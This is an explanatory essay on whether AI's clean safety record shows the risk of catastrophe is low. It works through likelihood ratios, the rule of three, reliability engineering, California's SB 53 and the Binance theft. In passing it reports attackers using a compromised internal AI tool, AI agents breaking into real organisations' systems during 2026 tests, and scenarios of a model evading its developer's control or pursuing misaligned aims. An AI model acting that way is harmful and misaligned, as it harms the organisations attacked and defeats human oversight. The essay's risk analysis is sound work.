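# Does the Absence of Past Catastrophe Say Anything About the Seriousness of AI Risk?

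## The argument from a clean record, and the words it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) has not yet caused a disaster that most people would call a catastrophe. Some conclude that the risk of one is small, and that governments, companies and researchers should focus instead on the harms AI already causes, such as fraud, bad medical advice and unfair automated decisions. Others think the worst outcomes, including human extinction, are likely enough to deserve attention first. Researchers had argued over this for years before it became a public dispute in September 2026.

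On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from its rival Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that Coxon was right. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Hubinger estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

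Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied on 10 September in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He agrees that AI is already doing harm and that many of its risks are real, and he thinks at least some people inside the companies sincerely hold the fears they describe. But he thinks the argument lacks a mechanism. Even if machines became superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how this leads to the death of every last human, and Marcus has never seen anyone from Coxon's camp do so with care. The best attempt he knows is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he finds weak on this point. He adds that a decade of extinction talk has mostly made the leading companies richer and more powerful. Coxon has conceded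 part of the complaint. Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey".

One argument is that AI has been around for a while and nothing terrible has happened, so nothing terrible is likely to happen. This is simpler than the argument Marcus makes, though a reader could easily take it from his headline. A convincing account of how a model could kill everyone would largely answer Marcus, but it would not answer someone who reasons from the record and wants to know why, if the danger is so great, nothing of the kind has happened yet.

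### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument from a clean record runs as follows.

1. People have used AI widely for years, and it has not caused a catastrophe.
2. If the risk of catastrophe were serious, one would probably have happened by now.
3. Future AI systems, and the ways people use them, will be similar enough to past ones for the record to carry over.
4. So the risk of catastrophe from AI is low.
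5. AI already harms people in ordinary use.
6. Harms that are certain and present deserve attention before harms that are improbable.
7. So the harms AI does now should come first.

Steps 1 to 4 make an evidential claim about what the past shows, and steps 5 to 7 make a priority claim about what people should do. A person can hold either claim without the other, although the two tend to come up together in conversation and are easily treated as one position.

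Franzen, a technology journalist, comes close to holding only the evidential conclusion, at least about extinction. He thinks extinction is unlikely because an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and because people would have other powerful AIs to fight back with. Neither reason relies on the clean record. He also doesn't put everyday harms first, since his main fear is that some people will use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others, which could itself be a catastrophe. A person might also accept that extinction is improbable and still rank it above everything else because of its scale. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion lives means eight million expected deaths.

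The priority claim can also be held on its own. A lawyer who represents people wrongly refused benefits by an automated system might accept Hubinger's 10% and still spend her whole career on present harms, because she can win those cases and can do nothing about superintelligence. Showing her that a clean record proves very little would not change her mind. Even a proof that the risk is low would not establish the priority claim without step 6, a judgement about values and about where effort does most good.

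### Terms

A *catastrophe* is a single event or process that causes mass deaths or comparable damage, such as an AI-designed pathogen that kills a hundred thousand people. The word has no agreed lower limit, so a claim that uses it should include a threshold. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove could qualify even if everyone survived.

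An *everyday harm* is one that AI does in ordinary use to one person or a limited group at a time, as when a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose of a medicine. *Accumulating harm* is the combined effect of everyday harms, whether they simply add up or build on each other. For instance, fake articles and reviews might each be trivial but together leave readers unable to tell which sources to trust. A *clean record* is a period of use without a catastrophe, even if many smaller harms occurred during it.

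A *hazard rate* is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time or use, given that none has happened so far. Hubinger's figure of 10% over ten years works out to a hazard rate of just over 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. The rate need not be constant, and people who worry about superintelligence generally expect it to rise as systems become more capable.

*Exposure* is the amount of use in a record that took place under conditions where the harm could have happened. For example, according to Claims Journal, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards in the command systems. They added that this could change if militaries brought AI models into the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. If they are right, the years without an AI-triggered nuclear war contain almost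 no exposure to that risk, however many people were using chatbots. The example also gives a reason to doubt step 3, because governments could change the conditions that kept the record clean.

A *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of evidence by how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a pessimist puts the hazard rate for an AI disaster with more than 50 deaths at 10% a year, and an optimist puts it at 1%. A year without such a disaster had a probability of 0.90 on the pessimist's view and 0.99 on the optimist's, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.90, or 1.1. That year favours the optimist's view only slightly. Step 2 is in effect the claim that the whole record yields a large ratio.

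### A legal threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), defines catastrophic risk from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of frontier AI, the most advanced models, to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on frontier AI safety.

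The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise "from a single incident", and the risk must be that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to it. The model must also be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
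- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law's definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover a lawful military strike planned with a model's help, however many people died. It also excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

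These numbers are a legislature's compromise, and they changed during drafting. The California State Assembly's (2025) analysis of the July 2025 draft gives the threshold as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final text in September halved the number of people and counted serious injuries as well as deaths, so an event that killed 70 people would have met the threshold only after the change.

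The words "single incident" restrict the definition more than either number does. Suppose that fraudsters used a model to cheat two million people out of $1,000 each, in two million separate conversations. The total loss would be $2 billion, twice the threshold, but no single incident would come near the threshold. The same is true of a model that contributed to one death in each of 500 unconnected cases. In government scandals over automated decisions, too, the harm was spread across many households over years. One reason to draft the law this way is that a developer can investigate and report an incident much more easily than a trend. But a record can be clean by California's standard however much harm accumulates from smaller incidents.

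The public also cannot yet consult an official tally. Developers must report harm of this kind to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office's annual anonymised summaries do not begin until 2027.

### Has anything crossed the line?

By December 2026, one event with some connection to AI had clearly passed the financial threshold. On 29 October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it.

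Binance published an incident report on 3 November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describe the sequence of events. In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance caught the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September they used fake interviewers from a fake company to approach a second engineer, who was looking for a job, and had him download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, and used that tool to compromise the machines of two wallet engineers. Nine days later they ran a malicious script with stolen credentials and began to empty the wallets.

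SB 53 counts intangible property, so stolen cryptocurrency qualifies. Partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November, leaving a loss of more than $3 billion from a single incident. AI's part in that loss is much harder to settle, because commentators have meant several different things by it.

One possible explanation for the hackers' improvement is that they used AI to research and deceive their targets. Claims Journal's *North Koreans Seen as Likely Hackers in Massive Binance Heist* (2026) reports that security experts infer this from the complexity and precision of recent attacks. This is weak evidence, because a group with years of practice would become more precise even without AI. Analysts at TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency thefts, mention face-to-face meetings with targets as another possible reason for the improvement. Despite its headline, Constantin's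 *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed the use of AI.

Another possible sign of AI is the speed of the theft. Sabin (2026), in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*, cites an estimate by the research firm Chainalysis that the thieves moved the money in as little as 20 minutes, too fast for a person to have approved each transaction. That is good evidence of automation, but an ordinary script can move money quickly without AI. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, suspects that AI improved the hackers' methods but finds no evidence that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) directly conducted the attack.

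The evidence is better for the role of Binance's own AI tool, because the company itself lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' means. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* presents the tool as central to the story. In Muncaster's more modest account, the tool was a way from one engineer's machine to two others. Muncaster does not name the model or describe what it did. The tool may have done something that ordinary office software could not, or it may simply have had access to too many computers. Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, says the attackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went, so it may never become clear which happened.

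| Test | Does the Binance theft meet it? |
|---|---|
| More than $1 billion lost in a single incident | Yes |
| An AI tool was one link in the chain | Yes, by Binance's own account |
| AI materially contributed to the loss | Unknown |
| An AI system attacked without meaningful human oversight | No evidence of it |
| Mass deaths | No |

Based on what investigators have made public, the theft exceeds SB 53's damage threshold but does not meet its conditions for the model's conduct. The AI agents that broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026 come closer to meeting the conduct conditions, but they caused far less than a billion dollars in damage.

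Even a full forensic account of the theft might not settle whether AI "caused" it. The attackers needed the fake interviews, the malware, the stolen credentials and, apparently, the AI tool. If they could easily have found another way into the same two machines, the tool made little difference. The FBI blames the same group for taking $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, so the group was already capable of a billion-dollar theft. Counting every disaster with AI anywhere in its chain of causes would be too broad, because as companies build AI into more of their work, almost every large industrial accident would eventually count as an AI catastrophe.

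So anyone who says that AI has caused no catastrophe has already chosen how much harm counts, over what period, and how large AI's share in it must be. A choice that makes step 1 easier to defend tends to make step 2 harder. If the threshold is human extinction, the record is indisputably clean, but even Hubinger's estimate gives little reason to expect extinction by now, so its absence is almost no evidence against him. If the threshold is a billion-dollar loss with an AI tool among the causes, a clean record would be much more informative, but the Binance case means the record isn't clean. It is also easy to confuse the two thresholds and conclude from humanity's survival that billion-dollar disasters are unlikely.

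A more useful threshold probably lies in between, such as an event that kills more than 50 people and would not have happened without AI. There is no agreed example of such an event. How reassuring that is depends on how many a dangerous technology would be expected to have caused in the time people have been using it.

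## How much a run of safe years can prove

Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, contrary to a common reply to the argument from a clean record. Its strength depends on how likely the evidence was to be noticed if the thing were there. Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 50% chance that her flat has mice. If it does, she has a 90% chance of noticing droppings within a month, and if it doesn't, she will find none. After a month without droppings, she should lower the probability of mice from 50% to 9%. If she had instead only glanced at the kitchen floor once, at noon, with a 2% chance of seeing a mouse even in an infested flat, then seeing none should lower the probability only to 49.5%.

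Before she looks, the tenant's probability is a weighted average of what it would be if she found droppings and what it would be if she found none. If finding droppings would raise it, finding none must lower it, and the more strongly the hypothesis predicted droppings, the larger the drop. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is therefore evidence of safety, and its strength depends on how likely a catastrophe would have been by now if AI were dangerous.

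### Four clean years

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so by December 2026 people had been using chatbots on a large scale for about four years. Here, a catastrophe means an event that kills more than 50 people and would not have happened without AI. We also assume, for now, that the hazard rate is the same every year.

If the annual hazard rate is h, the chance of n safe years in a row is (1 − h)^n. Four safe years have a probability of 0.99^4, or 0.96, for an optimist who puts the rate at 1%, and 0.9^4, or 0.66, for a pessimist who puts it at 10%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5 in the optimist's favour. After those four years, someone who began with even odds between the two views should favour the optimist's by about 59 to 41, while someone who began 90% sure of the pessimist's should still be 86% sure of it.

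The same calculation for other pairs of hazard rates gives very different results:

| Annual hazard rates compared | Chance of four clean years under each | Even odds become | Clean years needed to turn even odds into 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 50% | 0.96 and 0.06 | 94 to 6 | about 4 |
| 1% and 10% | 0.96 and 0.66 | 59 to 41 | about 31 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.996 and 0.96 | 51 to 49 | about 325 |

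Four years without a catastrophe make a high present hazard, such as 50% a year, hard to believe, but they barely help distinguish a low hazard of 1% from one of 0.1%. They therefore give almost no support to a critic who puts the annual chance of human extinction at a tenth of Hubinger's roughly 1%, even leaving aside that nobody would have survived to record an extinction.

Step 2 of the argument from a clean record therefore holds if a "serious" risk means roughly a 50% chance of catastrophe each year. But a 1% annual chance of an event that kills 100,000 people would also be serious by most standards, since it amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. At that level of risk, there would be a 96% chance of no such event in four years.

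A catastrophe would be far stronger evidence than a clean year. The pessimist gave a catastrophe ten times the probability that the optimist did, so one catastrophic year would shift the odds tenfold towards the pessimist, and it would take about 24 clean years to shift them back.

### The largest hazard that fits the record

Statisticians can also set a limit on the hazard without comparing two rival figures. They look for the highest rate that the record does not make implausible. By convention they rule out any rate under which so clean a run would have had less than a 5% chance. The limit after n clean years is then the solution of

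(1 − h)^n = 0.05, which is h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For four clean years this gives a limit of 53% a year. When n is large, the limit is roughly 3 divided by n, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − h is close to −h when h is small. After 100 clean years the rule gives 3% and the exact formula gives 2.95%. After four years the rule gives 75% instead of 53%, so a short record needs the exact formula. Lowering the limit to 10% would take about 28 clean years, and lowering it to 1% would take about 298.

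The four-year limit of 53% also depends on the choice of 95% confidence. At 50% confidence it would be 16%, and at 99% it would be 68%. The 95% means that if the true hazard were higher than 53%, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true hazard is below 53%.

People easily mistake a limit of this kind for a forecast. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) discusses an earlier case, the fear that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might destroy the Earth. In the scenario that physicists took most seriously, a collision would create a "killer strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert everything around it in a runaway reaction. Physicists had theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also pointed out that the Moon and the stars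 have survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. One group used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the chance of a sudden catastrophe over the collider's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million.

Kent objected that such figures are "bounds on the risk of catastrophe, not estimates of that risk". They are based on the absence of something people should have seen if the risk were larger. The true risk could be anywhere below the bound, including zero, as the theory implied. The physicists misread their own bound when they said the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. A risk of 2 in 100 million per decade, repeated over 50 million decades, would make the Earth's destruction more likely than not.

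Kent proposes judging whether a bound is reassuring by itself by asking whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk equaled the bound. With six billion people alive at the time, a risk of 2 in 100 million came to 120 expected deaths, and he thought it clear that nobody would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people.

AI's record does much worse on this test. No AI disaster has killed a million people either, so the 53% limit also applies to events of that size, and no government would knowingly accept a 53% annual chance of one. Anyone who feels safe must be relying on something besides the four years, such as a view about what the systems can do. A pessimist who quoted the 53% as an estimate would make the physicists' mistake in reverse, because the record is also consistent with a hazard of zero.

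### A figure for next year

Getting an estimate out of a clean record requires some assumption about how probable each hazard rate was to begin with. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the best-known one, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally probable before any evidence comes in. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of n clean years is 1/(n + 1) and the chance of n + 1 clean years is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second of these by the first gives the chance that the next year is clean, given that n already have been:

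(n + 1)/(n + 2).

After four years without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession gives a one in six chance of a catastrophe in the fifth.

The one in six figure deserves little trust as a forecast. At the end of 2022, with no record to go on, the same rule would have given a one in two chance of a catastrophe within a year, and the current figure mostly reflects that starting assumption. The rule also gives one in six for anything else that chatbots have not caused in four years, including things that nobody thinks possible. It is mainly useful for showing that a short record leaves a starting assumption largely intact.

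### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when they began using software to control aircraft and nuclear plants. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) starts from a standard often applied to airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this standard would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

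They then calculated that an observer with almost no prior knowledge who sees a system run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t. To reach even odds that the software will last a billion hours, engineers would therefore have to test it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure. After four years of AI without a catastrophe, the same formula gives an even chance of four more. It puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next year at one in five, slightly above Laplace's figure because the formula treats time as continuous.

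Engineers have prior knowledge, but Littlewood and Strigini show how heavily their conclusions can depend on it. In their example, an engineer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours must have put that chance at 46% before the test began.

A run of safe years is hard to interpret partly because software fails under specific and often obscure combinations of events. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

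*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied similar reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If driverless cars had about the same death rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would take the same fleet around 400 years and 8.8 billion miles.

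Waymo has since driven almost that first distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. According to its own comparison, human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about a thousand crashes that caused injuries, and its cars had 82% fewer. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) also found a large reduction, over roughly 50 million miles. But Waymo does not publish a comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, 271 million miles of driving would lead to about three deaths, too few to distinguish even a large improvement from luck.

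Estimating the rate of rare events therefore takes a much longer record than estimating the rate of common ones. Four years of AI use may be enough to measure how often chatbots give wrong medical advice and still be far too little to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

### Years or conversations

An optimist might object that we should count conversations with AI instead of years, because people have had an enormous number of them and each was a chance for something to go terribly wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been a trillion conversations, spread evenly over the four years. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next one causes a catastrophe is about one in a trillion. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit is three in a trillion.

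Those figures are far lower than one in six and 53% because they describe a single conversation, and the next year would contain another 250 billion. Over that year, Laplace's assumption gives a 20% chance of at least one catastrophe. At the limit of three in a trillion per conversation, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.75, and the chance of at least one would be 53%, the same limit that came from counting years. Counting conversations instead of years gives a smaller risk for each unit but adds no information about the risk for the whole year.

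The unit does change the answer if the amount of use changes. Suppose the number of conversations has doubled every year and will double again. The coming year would then contain more conversations than all the previous years together. Laplace's rule would give a 52% chance of a catastrophe that year if we count conversations, as the optimist does, but 17% if we count years.

It also matters whether every conversation is a genuine trial. Counting conversations treats a request for a soup recipe as a test of whether AI can help somebody build a weapon. Engineers face similar choices. Littlewood and Strigini note that flight-control software is most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so stating the risk per flight may make more sense than stating it per hour. They call choosing a measure "a matter of judgment". In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical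 Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a safety monitor that can block a driverless car's planned movements. They count each decision to allow or intervene as a trial, rather than each camera image.

For AI, what counts as a trial depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If the danger is that somebody uses a model to make a biological weapon, the relevant trials are serious attempts by capable people, and there may have been a handful or none. If the danger is that a new model behaves in some unforeseen way, each release might count as a trial, and ten releases without a catastrophe would put the 95% upper limit on the risk at 26% per release. A trillion conversations would be a trillion trials only if each of them could have led to disaster. People who agree on the arithmetic may therefore still disagree about what the clean record shows, and much of that dispute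 is about how AI could cause a catastrophe.

Counting conversations also assumes that they are independent of each other, which is doubtful when the same model takes part in millions of them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops that assumption. Early in testing, its cautious assessment stays close to the one that assumes independence, but the two diverge as successes accumulate, and further tests without failure can eventually lower confidence. This can happen because a tester would also see a very long streak if the tests were nearly copies of one another, in which case the later ones add little to the first.

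Salako and Muhammad also show that logs that omit the type of each failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Their monitor can fail by stopping the car needlessly or by letting it drive into danger, and a log might list four failures without distinguishing between the two. A record of "no catastrophe so far" contains almost no detail at all.

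### When there is more to go on than the record

People assessing a new aircraft always start with some relevant knowledge, and most people assessing AI do too. But when there have been few failures or none, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. Laplace's rule assumes a uniform prior, which treats every possible failure probability as equally likely. This is very pessimistic about a year of AI use, but *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that the same assumption can make results dangerously optimistic in safety-critical engineering.

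*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers a way around this, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend. She then considers every starting assumption that fits those beliefs and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose someone is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a driverless car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. She wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as they are. In the worst case consistent with her belief, there is a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer and a 10% chance that it is slightly less safe than a human driver. Her odds that the car is safe enough are then 9 to 1. To raise them to 19 to 1, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 2.1, which means 69 million miles without a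 death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If she had started with 10% confidence, she would need a ratio of 171, or 476 million miles without a death.

The same method can be applied to AI. Someone who starts out 90% confident that the annual hazard is at most 0.1% would need about seven years without a catastrophe to become 95% confident that it is below 10%, while someone who starts out only 10% confident of that 0.1% limit would need about 49. Zhao and colleagues point out that no amount of catastrophe-free operation can justify a claim stronger than the target the assessor started with, unless she has further evidence for it.

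The initial confidence therefore has to come from a reliable source. For a car, that might be simple backup systems that engineers can check thoroughly. Even then, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, warn that a careful advance assessment may be badly wrong, citing the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima.

In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) calculated the effect of that doubt. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, as claimed, but the other 10% have one on every hundredth flight. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model then faces a risk of about one in a thousand per flight, nearly all of it from the chance that the certifiers were wrong. Safe operation can remove this doubt quickly. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the model is almost certainly not one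 of the worse ones, and the risk is down to about 1.5 in 10 million.

A clean record is most useful here because the error to be detected is large. It does little to confirm the claimed accident rate of one in 10 million flights. By the rule of three, confirming it would take 30 million flights without an accident, so passengers have to rely on the certifiers' work for a long time.

Regulators can accept this because they do not need to predict an aircraft's whole working life at once. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of the Airbus A320 series, which had made more than 62 million flights, although flight tests before certification might amount to only about a thousand. Together with the evidence from design and checking, a thousand flights can justify six months of service with a small fleet. Those six months then help to justify the next six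 with a larger one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose this approach for introducing new systems in general in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. It depends on use growing slowly enough for each increase to be justified by the record so far. If a company gives a new model to hundreds of millions of people in its first week, most of the exposure comes before that model has any record to learn from.

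## Whether the safety of weak systems tells us about strong ones

The calculations about clean years mostly assume that the hazard rate stays the same from year to year. This is a fair approximation for a fleet of identical aircraft. But AI systems change every few months, and a record of old models predicts what new ones will do only if the two are alike in the ways that matter for safety. Step 3 of the argument from a clean record is the assumption that they are.

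David Hume explained in 1748 why any assumption of this kind is hard to justify. Anyone who infers the future from the past assumes that the future will resemble the past, and defending this by saying that it always has relies on the same assumption. But Hume's problem affects all reasoning from experience, so it gives no special reason to distrust AI's record. Bertrand Russell's example from 1912 is more helpful. A farmer feeds a chicken every day of its life, and the chicken comes to expect food whenever it sees him, until one day he wrings its neck. The chicken had a long and accurate record but no idea why the farmer was feeding it. If he was fattening it for slaughter, each meal brought its death closer, and a chicken that knew this would have grown more worried each time it was fed.

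How reassuring AI's clean record is also depends on why it is clean.

### A hazard that starts at a threshold

Suppose two people disagree about whether AI can cause a catastrophe, again meaning an event that kills more than 50 people and would not have happened without AI. One holds the threshold view, that the hazard is zero until AI reaches a certain level of capability and 20% a year from then on. The other holds the harmless view, that the hazard is zero at every level of capability.

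While AI stays below the threshold, a year without a catastrophe has a probability of 1 under both views. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the year is not evidence for either view. This remains true however many such years or conversations accumulate.

Once systems pass the threshold, a year without a catastrophe has a probability of 0.8 on the threshold view and 1 on the harmless view, so each such year multiplies the odds in favor of the harmless view by 1.25. Someone who began with even odds would be 56% sure of the harmless view after one such year and would need 13 or 14 to be 95% sure.

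In practice nobody knows where the threshold is, if there is one. Suppose that on the threshold view it is equally likely to be at any of ten levels, and that AI reaches one new level each year. The chance of k clean years in a row, for k up to 10, is then

[(10 − k) + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8^k] / 10.

After four years this comes to 0.84. If someone began with even odds between the two views, the table shows what they should think at the start of various years, provided every earlier year was clean.

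| Year | Confidence in the threshold view | Chance of a catastrophe during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 46% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 31% | 6.2% |
| 15 | 13% | 2.6% |

Each year without a catastrophe makes the threshold view less probable, but for the first ten years the danger in the coming year keeps growing, because AI is more and more likely to have passed the threshold, if it exists. A person could therefore say without contradiction that the record has made her more optimistic about AI and that next year will be the most dangerous so far. Further years without a catastrophe reduce the risk only after year ten, when AI has passed every level where the threshold could be.

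A pessimist can also use a threshold as an excuse. The pessimist in this example commits to ten levels in advance and loses some credibility with each year that passes without a catastrophe. If he instead raised the threshold every time nothing happened, as people who predict disaster by a given date have sometimes done, no safety record could count against him.

### Sixty years without an intelligence explosion

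El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, offers a better version of the argument from a clean record. He looks for the earlier developments that are supposed to lead to a disaster, rather than counting the years without one.

El Louadi disputes an argument that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. According to this argument, a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" would produce a superintelligence, whose aims might conflict with ours and lead it to kill us. El Louadi replies that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that resists correction. He thinks their absence after sixty years "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about a near-term existential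 catastrophe.

Most of those sixty years are worth very little as evidence. Good's loop begins when machines can do the work of the people who design them, and no computer of 1975 or 1995 came close. People who believed Good and people who thought him wrong would both have expected nothing to happen in those decades. The last few years matter much more, and El Louadi has four main arguments about them:

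- attempts at self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off;
- human researchers, and never the models, came up with every major advance in model design from 2023 to 2025;
- performance rose smoothly as developers used more computing power, with no sudden change of pace;
- progress became more expensive, with annual research spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

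He uses the smooth curves to answer people who say that the explosion will start only when capability reaches a critical level. But steady growth in capability doesn't rule out a threshold in what that capability makes possible, just as a car can accelerate smoothly through the speed at which its tyres lose their grip.

El Louadi's chart of progress from 2012 to 2025 also could not have shown the acceleration he was looking for. He drew its main line by converting growth in computing power into predicted performance with a fixed formula. If AI had begun to speed up research by finding better algorithms, the line would have looked the same. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, looked at measured performance instead. On three of its four metrics, progress sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models started with a one-off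 jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth metric showed no acceleration.

The MMLU figures are weak evidence for a different reason. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

### What changed in 2026

El Louadi acknowledges that data up to 2025 do not rule out a later acceleration. A year later, there is good evidence of one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts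 for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Both numbers are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so outsiders have to take much of the case on trust.

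El Louadi proposed a test: if an intelligence explosion were under way, each improvement should take less human effort and computing power than the one before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how far human effort has fallen. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently its algorithms use that power. If capability is growing twice as fast and computing power is growing no faster than before, the algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times. Finding better algorithms takes researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that output is proportional to the square root of each, so with the same computing power, doubling the output would take about four times the labour and tripling it about nine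 times. She raises the estimate to roughly 10 times because researchers use up the easy ideas first.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, although such self-reports are weak evidence. Anthropic has also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. Even if the true speed-up is well below 10 times, the company now seems to need much less human work for each improvement. That meets the human half of El Louadi's test, but it doesn't prove an explosion, since a very good tool that gave researchers a single large boost would have the same effect at first.

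Nobody has yet shown a system that keeps improving its successors without people directing the work. Anthropic's model Claude writes much of the company's code, but Anthropic says that engineers still direct and review the work. No AI system has killed large numbers of people while pursuing aims its developers did not intend, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how models broke into real organisations' systems during tests.

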